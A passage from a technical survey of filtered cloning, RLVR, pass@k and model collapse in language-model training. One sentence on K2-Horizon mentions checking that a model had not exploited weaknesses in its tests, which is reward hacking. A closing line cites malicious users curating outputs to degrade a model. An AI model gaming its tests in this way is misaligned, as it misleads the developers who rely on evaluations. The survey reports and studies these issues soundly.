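The restarted models also kept their abilities outside the training task. Training on mathematics or programming caused no major decline on any of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems. The model trained on MATH did better than the base model when it reasoned step by step. The same model also took the 2023 Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, which the researchers marked by hand, and beat every other model in the comparison except GPT-4.

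Restarting from the base model can produce a worse model if the training run is short. The EM guarantee requires the new policy to fit the filtered data at least as well as the current policy does. Training that continues from the current policy starts at that level, while training from the base model has to reach it first.

Restarting also cannot remove mistakes in the dataset. If a bad argument passes the filter, the base model learns it in the next round and may then reproduce it in the training data for the following round.

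### Filtered data in reasoning models since 2025

In several reasoning models from 2025 and 2026, filtered cloning is one stage in a longer process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. It became good at mathematics and programming, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. For the final model, R1, the developers used four stages:

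1. They fine-tuned a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
3. They had the resulting model write several solutions to each of a large set of problems, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
4. They trained this new model by reinforcement learning again.

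Stage 3 is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the usual name for filtered cloning in language models. Like STaR and ReST-EM, it restarts from the base model. It produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the developers added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other general tasks. A supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives the exact total as 804,745. Nearly half of these examples were mathematics and about a quarter were code.

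Besides selecting correct answers, the filter removed solutions whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The reward in stage 2 had already favoured a consistent language, although this slightly reduced performance. Filtering gave the developers another way to make the reasoning readable, and the fresh start let them combine it with general skills.

For at least some of the data, DeepSeek also addressed the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning. Where a simple rule could not check the answer, another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the solution with a reference. The *Nature* supplement reproduces an example of its instructions, under which a solution is correct only if both the reasoning and the conclusion agree with the reference. This is stricter than STaR's filter, but it relies on a language model, which can overlook mistakes.

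DeepSeek also fine-tuned other models on the examples from stage 3. One of them, a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size reached 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead. The smaller model therefore did better by imitating a stronger model's successes than by learning from its own.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes such recipes as a loop of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in which each stage collects material for the next. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which successful solutions from preliminary reinforcement learning runs were added to the data for supervised fine-tuning.

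*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) follows DeepSeek's sequence more closely. Its developers trained a model for physical tasks by reinforcement learning, had it make a few attempts at each question, and kept those whose answers passed the test used as the reward. They then trained a clean copy of the pretrained model on these attempts and used it to start a second stage of reinforcement learning. They explain that reinforcement learning improves reasoning but takes a lot of resources to extend it to a broad range of questions. Training on filtered samples extends it with fewer resources.

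Other filters check how the model reached its answer. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains models to answer weather questions using software tools. An attempt qualifies only if the answer is correct and the model called the tool the question required. This excludes answers the model guessed without looking at the data. The filter keeps at most two attempts per question, choosing those with fewer errors and steps. A model with 4 billion parameters passed the main checks in 31.7% of its attempts, and one with 27 billion passed in 55.0%, so the larger model began with more of its own successes to learn from.

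In many recent projects, the successful attempts come from a different model. *Marathoner* (2026) had the large model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 computer tasks with three different sets of tools, then trained a much smaller model on the 40,820 successful attempts. *OneSearch-VL* (2026) also uses a stronger model's attempts and filters them with two checks. One compares the final answer with a reference, and the other rejects attempts that contradict the search results, repeat themselves needlessly or make no effective use of a tool.

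These projects use the same filter as a self-imitation loop, but a separate teacher produces the data. The model being trained can therefore learn solutions it would never have found itself, which gets around its own support limit. However, the data do not change as the model improves, so further progress requires new attempts by the teacher or another kind of training.

Failed attempts can also be useful. The *K2-Horizon* (2026) family of open models first trained on all the data generated for it, mainly by two other models, including the failed attempts. It trained on the correct attempts again near the end, as the learning rate fell. Similarly, the kitchen robot learned useful movements from incomplete attempts before it trained on the best ones. When the developers later evaluated the largest model on computer tasks, they also examined its successful runs to check that it had solved the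 tasks and not just exploited weaknesses in the tests.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains a model on its own output without filtering it for success. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and then combined them into a single student model. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. This method replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once. The student can learn from wrong answers as well as right ones because the specialist provides better probabilities at every step.

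*ReST-RL* (2025) still filters by reward, selecting promising beginnings of solutions. It then has the model write new continuations from those points and improves them by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In its experiments on programming tasks, this worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning that started every attempt from the beginning.

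## Policy gradients compared, and whether training exceeds the starting model

DeepSeek used filtered cloning for one stage of R1's training and reinforcement learning for two others. With 0/1 rewards and fresh samples, both methods first move the policy in the same direction. They differ in how they treat failed attempts, how long they reuse old data and how much weight they give each question. Reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

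### What failed attempts add

Most policy gradient methods for language models descend from REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992. It multiplies the gradient for each answer by the reward minus a baseline b:

(R(y) − b) × ∇ log π(y)

Answers that score above the baseline become more probable, and answers that score below it become less probable. With rewards of 0 and 1, a natural baseline is the model's current success rate p on the question. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, show that this choice makes the average squared size of R − b as small as possible. They also split the gradient into successes and failures, which for a single question gives

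p(1 − p) × (average of ∇ log π over successes − average over failures)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest for questions the model solves half the time, and zero for questions it always or never solves.

GRPO estimates p from a group of attempts at the same question, while PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward. If one attempt in a group of eight is correct, the baseline is 0.125, so the success has a weight of 0.875 and each failure −0.125. GRPO also divides these weights by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, giving 2.65 and −0.38.

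With unlimited fresh samples, the failures would be redundant. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making the successes more probable would be the same update as making the failures less probable. With eight samples, the baseline makes a difference. If all eight attempts are correct, the update with the baseline is zero, but cloning still makes those eight more probable and correct answers that weren't sampled less probable. Over many rounds of cloning, the model can lose variety by chance, even on questions it already answers perfectly.

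If all eight attempts at a question fail, the model learns nothing from them under either cloning or GRPO. A method that uses rewards of 1 and −1 without a baseline makes all eight answers less probable, without any evidence about what should replace them.

### Reusing old attempts

Old failures are more dangerous to reuse than old successes. When a policy clones a fixed set of successes, it eventually matches the data and stops changing. Lowering the probability of a fixed set of failures has no such end point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. The training objective therefore keeps improving while the rest of the model breaks down. Fresh data prevent this, since an answer the model has stopped giving no longer appears in the batch.

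*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* makes old failures safer to train on by reducing their weight as they become less probable, while successes keep their full weight. If the model gave a wrong answer with probability 0.10 when it produced the data but now gives it with probability 0.01, that failure counts a tenth as much.

The researchers tested this on Llama 3 8B with 16 stored solutions to each GSM8K question. Plain REINFORCE improved at first, but by the end most of its solutions no longer contained a readable answer. PPO soon stopped improving because it no longer learns from an example once the answer's probability has changed by more than about 20%. Training on successes alone was stable but substantially less accurate than the new method, which gained most on questions the model had rarely or never solved.

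Accuracy was highest when successes made up only 10–20% of the total weight. The baseline can set this balance. If half the attempts are successes and the rewards are 1 and −1, a baseline of 0.7 gives each success a weight of 0.3 and each failure a weight of −1.7, so successes make up 15% of the total weight. A baseline of −1 gives failures no weight, which makes the method equivalent to filtered cloning.

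Over several rounds with new data, the researchers also tried keeping only the first correct solution out of 64 and filling the rest of the batch with failures. This method reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for random selection. It helped less in the early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where the model produced few correct solutions.

Where the training data comes from matters even if imitation only prepares a model for reinforcement learning. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used different imitation methods to fine-tune small models on about 100,000 correct logic puzzle solutions written by a larger model. They then trained all the small models with the same reinforcement learning procedure. For Qwen3-1.7B, the imitation method that scored best before reinforcement learning scored worst after it.

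They suspect that the recorded solutions often continue in ways the smaller model would not, so it learns opening steps that it cannot follow up. Their remedy gives each token more weight if the smaller model is likely to continue as the recording does. This raised the final score from 13.1% to 38.3%. A model that has just generated its own data doesn't need this correction, because the recorded continuations are its own.

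### Filtered cloning against GRPO and PPO

In an early comparison, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) found that filtered cloning slightly outperformed PPO for Llama-2 models trained on GSM8K. For filtered cloning, they sampled 96 solutions per question, discarded wrong and duplicate ones, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the rest. Two rounds of this brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 48%, compared with 46% for the best version of PPO and 41% for fine-tuning on human solutions. The 13-billion-parameter model reached 53% with filtered cloning and 51% with PPO.

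Havrilla and colleagues also trained a conditioned policy on solutions with every step labeled good or bad. It reached 45% and 51%. When it generated its own labels, it often wrote "bad" and then continued with valid steps to the right answer, so it had not learned what the labels meant.

The researchers offered two reasons why the simple method did so well. First, text generation involves no chance events outside the model, which suits cloning. Second, the models explored little, so PPO had few new kinds of solution to learn from. The share of questions the models solved at least once in 96 attempts levelled off early in training.

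A year later, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, ran a closer comparison on about 860,000 mathematics problems. They tuned each method's settings separately and generated four answers per problem. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
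| Filtered cloning | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Filtered cloning with correction for old data | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE without all-right and all-wrong problems | 56.4% | 28.5% |

The correction in the third row is PPO's, which multiplies each token's weight by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and stops raising the probability once the ratio passes a limit. With this correction, training on successes alone scored within a point of GRPO on both models.

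Corrected cloning was also faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. By then, the entropy of the cloned policy had fallen sharply, so the model produced few new kinds of solution. Raising the upper limit on the ratio kept the entropy steadier and improved the later results. Failed attempts therefore seem to help mainly by preserving variety.

But not all failures helped. REINFORCE used rewards of 1 and −1, and its largest improvement came from leaving out problems on which every attempt had failed. GRPO ignores those problems automatically. Xiong and colleagues conclude that ignoring them explains most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE, and that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards contributes little.

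Wen and colleagues compared GRPO with imitation of a much larger model's solutions. On MATH-500, a subset of the MATH competition problems, imitation lowered the score of Qwen3-1.7B from 56.4% to 52.2%, while GRPO raised it to 59.4%. For the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, imitation raised the score from 22.0% to 24.2% and GRPO raised it to 36.2%.

On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, GRPO raised the smallest model's accuracy from 11.8% to 16.3%. But it lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 54.3% to 43.5%.

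### One attempt or 256

That second measure is pass@16. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and the second in only 0.01%.

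| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 63.6% | 50.1% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51.3% |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, but the untrained model is better for someone who can generate 256 answers and check them all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in several model families, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

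They concluded that the training makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. It also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. But a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k, so a teacher's solutions could add problem-solving ability that the model's own attempts did not.

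### Why rare solutions disappear

The exact policy gradient raises a problem's success rate if the policy can set its probabilities for each problem separately. The decline in rare solutions must therefore come from finite sampling and from sharing one network across all problems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group 85% of the time. GRPO then gets no signal from that problem, while updates for other problems keep changing the network.

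*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and hurts when the model gives the correct answer only rarely.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most updates can hardly raise pass@256. If the model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. Training on that problem can make success more reliable, but it also makes the model's solutions more alike.

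Treating a single success in eight attempts as proof that a problem is within easy reach slightly overstates the case. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% will have at least one success in 4% of groups of eight, but its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is only 72%.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after five passes would have kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1 and avoided much of the loss in pass@256.

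### Three objections to the pass@k result

One objection is that pass@k at large k can count lucky guesses as ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average, which gives a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. A base model with more varied answers could therefore look more capable than it is.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck, showed the same pattern as mathematics. Guessing evidently doesn't explain the whole effect, although six problems are too few to show how much it matters on the hardest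 mathematics. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that found a more favourable result for reinforcement learning when they assessed the reasoning as well as the answer.

The way a program reads answers can also distort pass@1. Chen and colleagues accepted any correct boxed answer, wherever it appeared. This raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, so part of the apparent gain from training comes from learning to present answers properly. On MATH-500, they measured 64.5% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Xiong and colleagues measured 41.3%, although the two groups also sampled at different temperatures. Their GRPO-trained versions scored much closer together, at 77.5% and 81.3%, so the measured gain from training was 13 points for Chen and colleagues and 40 points for Xiong and colleagues.

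Another objection is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) makes the best-known case for longer training. Cai and colleagues acknowledge evidence that long, carefully controlled runs can expand what a model can solve, while Yue and colleagues had left open whether they could. But extra time alone is not enough. In the 20-pass run, repeating 7,500 problems mostly made the model more certain about those it could already solve.

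A third reply is that a model can combine skills it already has into a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, the success rate becomes 0.7⁵, or 17%. The model then has a 77% chance of solving the problem within eight attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

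To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four algebraic systems with unfamiliar rules, so that models could not have memorised the answers. They used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. After training, the models reliably solved some problems that they had almost never solved before. The product of the success rates for the individual steps predicted success on whole chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse because training raised the average reward without protecting every skill.

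### Very small probabilities are not zero

Wang and colleagues treat a problem as impossible for a model if the model fails it in all 128 attempts. But this test would label the five-step problem impossible 73% of the time, even though the model has a 0.24% chance of solving it on each attempt.

The support limit is just as loose for language models, which give almost every answer some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would solve every problem given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether a solution is "already in the base model" therefore depends on how many attempts we allow.

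Selection cannot strengthen an answer that never appears in training, but practice on related problems can make that answer more likely. In the algebra experiment, the model's success rate on chains of operations rose even though it never trained on one. STaR stopped improving when there were no easier problems available to raise its success rate on harder ones.

So training can make a correct answer likely enough to sample even though the model has never sampled it before. The mathematics of selection explains only what happens after the answer first appears. Before then, its probability depends on whether the problems share steps and on how the network generalises, which no theorem in this field predicts well.

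### Experiments that look for new solutions

Chen and colleagues identified the problems that the untrained model failed in all 256 attempts and tested them again after each pass of training. Some became solvable, most of them early on. But a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

Chance alone would produce some of these crossings. A model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and might well solve it in the next 256 without further training.

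Their second experiment is more convincing because it compares totals. They trained separate models on problems solved in zero, one, four or eight of eight attempts. On the harder benchmarks, training only on problems with zero successes raised pass@256 above the untrained model's score. Training on problems solved more often tended to lower it.

This result is surprising because those updates contain no correct answer to imitate. Every attempt has a reward of −1, so training only makes the sampled wrong answers less probable. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, other wrong answers 9.9% of the time and the correct answer 0.1% of the time. If training cuts the most common answer to 50% and the rest grow in proportion, the correct answer rises to 0.5%. The model's pass@256 then goes from 23% to 72%, even though it may never have sampled the correct answer during training.

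Xiong and colleagues found that the same kind of problem hurt average accuracy on single attempts. The two results are compatible because taking probability away from common wrong answers spreads it over many alternatives, most of which are also wrong. This helps someone who can check 256 attempts, but not someone who reads only one.

Chen and colleagues then built a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 points on all four of their benchmarks. The next table shows pass@256.

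| Benchmark | Untrained model | REINFORCE | Weighted towards unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method avoided the loss of rare solutions that Yue and colleagues had found, so reinforcement learning does not always cause that loss. The evidence that it expanded the range of problems the model can solve is weaker. Three of the scores barely changed after training, and the ten-point gain on AIME comes from three problems out of 30. All the results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

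Cai and colleagues achieved a larger increase with a little help from a teacher. They sampled the model 256 times on each problem to find the limit of its ability. They chose ten problems that it solved only after about 32 attempts or more and ten that were just too hard for it to solve, and fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to these 20. They then trained it with GRPO, and repeated the whole procedure three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5.

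The teacher's solutions let the model solve some hard problems often enough for GRPO to learn from them. Like training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, this gets around the support limit by adding information from outside the loop, but it needs far fewer examples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* lists teachers, search and tools among the ways to reach solutions that a model almost never samples.

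Other researchers have looked for new abilities inside the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, recognisable patterns in a network's internal activity. It found 13 that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as reasoning behaviour that training built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for arithmetic. It found that training changed which outputs the model favours, but not how the model internally represents its errors.

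Both findings may be right, since they concern different patterns, but neither shows which problems a model can newly solve. Success rates under a fixed number of attempts are still better evidence for that. They show that ordinary training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes known solutions more reliable and loses some rare ones. They also show that training can let a model find solutions that were practically unreachable before, when it improves shared steps or concentrates on unsolved problems.

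### When checking is easier than producing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ask why online training, which fits a reward model to human preferences and then trains a policy on its scores, can work better than training the policy on the preferences directly. After all, the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the data, and the policy's new samples add none. The researchers prove that under idealised conditions, including equally flexible policies and reward models, both methods produce the same policy.

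In practice they do not. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this with small Pythia language models that summarise online posts, using GPT-4o as the judge. Both routes used DPO, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The offline version used pairs that people had judged. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model picked the best and the worst as a new pair.

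Summaries from the 1.4-billion-parameter offline model beat human-written ones 49.7% of the time. A second pass over the same data raised this to 52.2%. Online training on top of the offline model raised it to 59.3% without any further human judgements.

Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a gap between generation and verification. Recognising a good summary is often easier than writing one, so a network needs fewer examples to learn to judge summaries than to write them. Online training then searches only for policies that score well with this simple judge, while offline training searches among all policies, including many that fit the same preferences by accident.

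Two experiments removed the gap in difficulty between writing a summary and judging it. In one, summaries could have only two words, so writing one was about as easy as judging it, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other, the score counted word overlap with a reference summary that the model never saw. Judging was then as hard as writing, because a perfect judge would have to know the reference text. The offline model scored 0.354 and the online one 0.352. None of the five other explanations tested fit the results. All of this evidence comes from small models and one kind of task.

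In mathematics and programming, developers often do not need to train a model to judge attempts, because they can use an answer key or a set of program tests. These checks also add information that the model's samples lack. If one attempt in eight is correct, finding out which one provides up to three bits. The checks do not compare the method with a human solution, so a model can pass them with an argument that no person has written. The quality of human solutions therefore does not limit how good the model can become through the loop, just as the quality of expert games did not limit AlphaGo Zero.

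## Retraining on outputs that users selected

Users can unintentionally provide a check similar to the answer keys and program tests that developers set up. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program, tries it, and posts it online only if it works. If the company behind the chatbot trains its next model on text from the web, that model imitates a filtered sample of its predecessor's outputs. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, argue that this amounts to reinforcement learning with an implicit reward, since users' choices determine what counts as success.

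### Planning puzzles in place of users

They simulated the process with Qwen3 4B, a small open language model, and three kinds of planning puzzle. In Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of up to ten blocks. In Rovers, it directs up to five Mars robots that collect samples, take pictures and send back results. In Sokoban, it pushes up to seven boxes to their goals but can never pull them, so a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good. Each domain had 1,000 tasks and its own series of models. One generation works as follows:

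1. The current model attempts every task, writing out its reasoning and then a plan.
2. A program called VAL, standing in for the users, checks whether the plan is valid.
3. The valid attempts join those of all earlier generations. If a task has several, only the one with the shortest plan stays, and ties go to the one with the least reasoning.
4. The original Qwen model learns to imitate this collection and becomes the next generation.

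The main text describes step 4 as further training of the latest model, but according to the appendix, every generation restarted from the original model, as in STaR.

The table shows how many of the 1,000 tasks each generation solved, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the results for models trained on all their attempts, valid or not.

| Generation | Blocksworld | Rovers | Sokoban | Blocksworld without selection |
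|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 52.0 | 41.0 | 32.6 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 109.6 | 131.0 | 58.0 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 132.0 | 201.0 | 72.6 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 148.6 | 206.6 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| 4 | 142.0 | 192.3 | 93.7 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 154.0 | 205.6 | 96.6 | 79.3 |

Over five generations, the number of solved tasks rose by 196% in Blocksworld, 401% in Rovers and 196% in Sokoban. Progress nearly stopped after the third generation in Blocksworld and Rovers, and slowed in Sokoban. The final models still failed on about 80% to 90% of the tasks.

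Selection accounts for most of the gain in Blocksworld. With selection, the fifth generation solved 102 more tasks than the original model after training on 356 attempts. Without it, the gain was only 27 tasks, even though the model trained on 4,017 attempts. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the 27-task gain to a better grasp of the planning language and the instructions. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 may also have averaged out some blunders, as low-temperature sampling did for the chess transcripts.

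Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's plans had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. When two generations solved the same task, their plans were often equally long, so the longer plans seem to come from harder tasks rather than unnecessary steps.

### Testing on the training tasks

Each generation attempted the same 1,000 tasks that had supplied its training data, so a model could have scored well by memorising plans. The training set contained at most one attempt per task, so the fifth Blocksworld generation had seen solutions to 356 different tasks. It solved only 154 of the 1,000 tasks on average, which suggests that memorisation was not the main cause of its score.

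The same figure shows that the models learned to solve some tasks without having seen a solution. The original model solved about 52 tasks per pass, so it could have solved at most about 260 different tasks in five passes. The first five models, generations 0 to 4, solved at least 356 between them. When a model first solved each of these tasks, the training data contained no plan for it.

The loop did more than make the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. The original model solved an average of 52 Blocksworld tasks per run but only five in all three runs, so it solved at most 146 different tasks. By the same reasoning, the three fifth-generation models solved at least 212. The comparison slightly favours the later models, because they came from separate training runs and may have had different strengths. It also covers only three attempts, whereas the losses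 that Yue and colleagues found appeared after tens or hundreds.

These gains all occurred within a single domain, and the best comparison for unfamiliar domains comes from a model that learned in a different way. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 examples from ten planning domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of tasks in those domains and for none of the tasks in two others. Its plans for the new domains had correct syntax and seldom broke the rules, but they tended to go in circles or wander without getting closer to the goal. The model had learned which actions were allowed, but not how to choose actions that would lead to an unfamiliar goal. Corrêa's models might do better because they learned from their own attempts, but their higher scores on familiar puzzles are not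 evidence that they would.

### A preference for short plans

The selection favors shorter plans among those that VAL accepts. Suppose a task has valid plans of 10 and 14 steps, and each generation finds one or the other with equal probability. After five generations, the 14-step plan is still in the training data only if all five found it, a 1 in 32 chance. A reward of 1 for any valid plan would be the same for both.

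Corrêa and colleagues included this rule because users are more likely to keep a solution that is simple or elegant. The rule also improved performance, as keeping several attempts per task or breaking ties at random gave worse results, but it did not noticeably shorten the plans. In *Self-Improvement for Fast, High-Quality Plan Generation*, Gojayev, Painter and colleagues explicitly aim to improve plan quality. They add a graph search that combines several of the model's outputs into better plans before each round of fine-tuning.

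The tie-break, which favored shorter reasoning, may have had more influence. Plans for the same task often had the same length, so the tie-break would often have decided which attempt was kept. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, but here the average length changed by only about 2,000 tokens per domain and fell slightly in two of the three domains. Corrêa and colleagues present this as a difference from reinforcement learning, but the tie-break could have caused it.

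### The claim about REINFORCE

Corrêa and colleagues state that iterative deployment is a special case of REINFORCE with binary rewards. For fresh samples from the current model, this is the gradient equivalence already derived for filtered cloning. Their data also include successes from earlier generations, and the proof in their appendix gives each valid attempt y at task x an effective reward proportional to

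(1 − λ) + λ × π_β(y | x) / π_θ(y | x)

Here λ is the share of old attempts in the data, π_β is the policy that produced them and π_θ is the current policy. The reward is therefore no longer binary. Suppose half the data are old. A valid plan that the old policy produced 10% of the time and the current one produces 1% of the time gets a reward of 5.5, while a valid plan with those percentages reversed gets 0.55. Training therefore favours the valid plan that the current policy produces much less often than the old one did.

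To follow the gradient of the current policy's success rate, training would have to weight each old attempt by the inverse ratio, π_θ/π_β. The experiment used no such weights. The formula correctly describes what plain cloning does with old data, but it supports the claim about binary rewards only if there are no old attempts or the old and current policies match.

The experiment departs from the theorem in other ways too. Training for each generation started from the original model, so at the start only generation 0's attempts were samples from the current policy. Training made two passes over the data, but the equivalence holds only for the first step. Keeping the shortest plan also makes an attempt's reward depend on the other attempts.

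The loop can improve the policy even when it doesn't follow the policy gradient, but keeping old data slows the improvement. If the developers of the internet provider's chatbot had pooled the successes from equally large first and second batches, the second round would have brought the chatbot to 41.7% instead of 49.1%, because the first batch contains so many recommendations to restart the router.

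### Selection and model collapse

Model collapse is the decline of a model that trains repeatedly on the output of its predecessors. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues reused outputs without selecting them and found that rare kinds of output disappeared. In the simplest case, each generation is a bell curve fitted to samples from the previous one. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that the curve's variance shrinks to zero, which happens even if no one prefers average outputs. With 100 samples per generation and a standard maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation, so about 37% is left after 100 generations.

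Corrêa and colleagues saw no clear signs of collapse in ten generations, but they leave open whether selection prevents collapse or only delays it. Their experiment can't show which, because the models trained without selection did not collapse within five generations either.

The theory suggests that selection changes what survives but does not preserve variety. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model a user who sees K outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is how much the user likes it. As K grows, training on the chosen outputs approaches

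p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^{r(x)} / (average of e^r under p_t)

where p_t(x) is the probability that the model of round t produces x. This is reward-weighted regression with exponential weights. An image style that users like by one unit more than the alternative gains on it by a factor of 2.72 per round, so it can grow from 1% of the output to 60% in five rounds. With a small K the change is slower, since one round can never multiply an output's probability by more than K.

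Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises to the highest level the first model could reach, while the variance of e^r falls to zero. In the limit of large K, t rounds of retraining give the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises a learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty has strength 1/t, so it weakens with every round.

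If all valid plans were equally good, then in the exact theory retraining would remove only the invalid plans and keep the valid ones in their original proportions. With a finite sample, some valid plans would still be lost by chance, just as the bell curve loses variance, and selecting for the shortest plans would also remove longer valid ones.

Ferbach and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the simulated user preferred aeroplanes, the model ended up producing little else. They then rewarded images that a classifier identified confidently, whatever the class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

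When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the real data. When each selection is made from four outputs, their proof applies only if selected outputs make up less than a quarter of the training data.

Real data does not solve every problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* describes a dispute over whether keeping all earlier data prevents collapse or only postpones it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when malicious users chose some of the outputs. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) adds that selection can itself reduce diversity if the selectors have seen only a narrow part of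 the real data.

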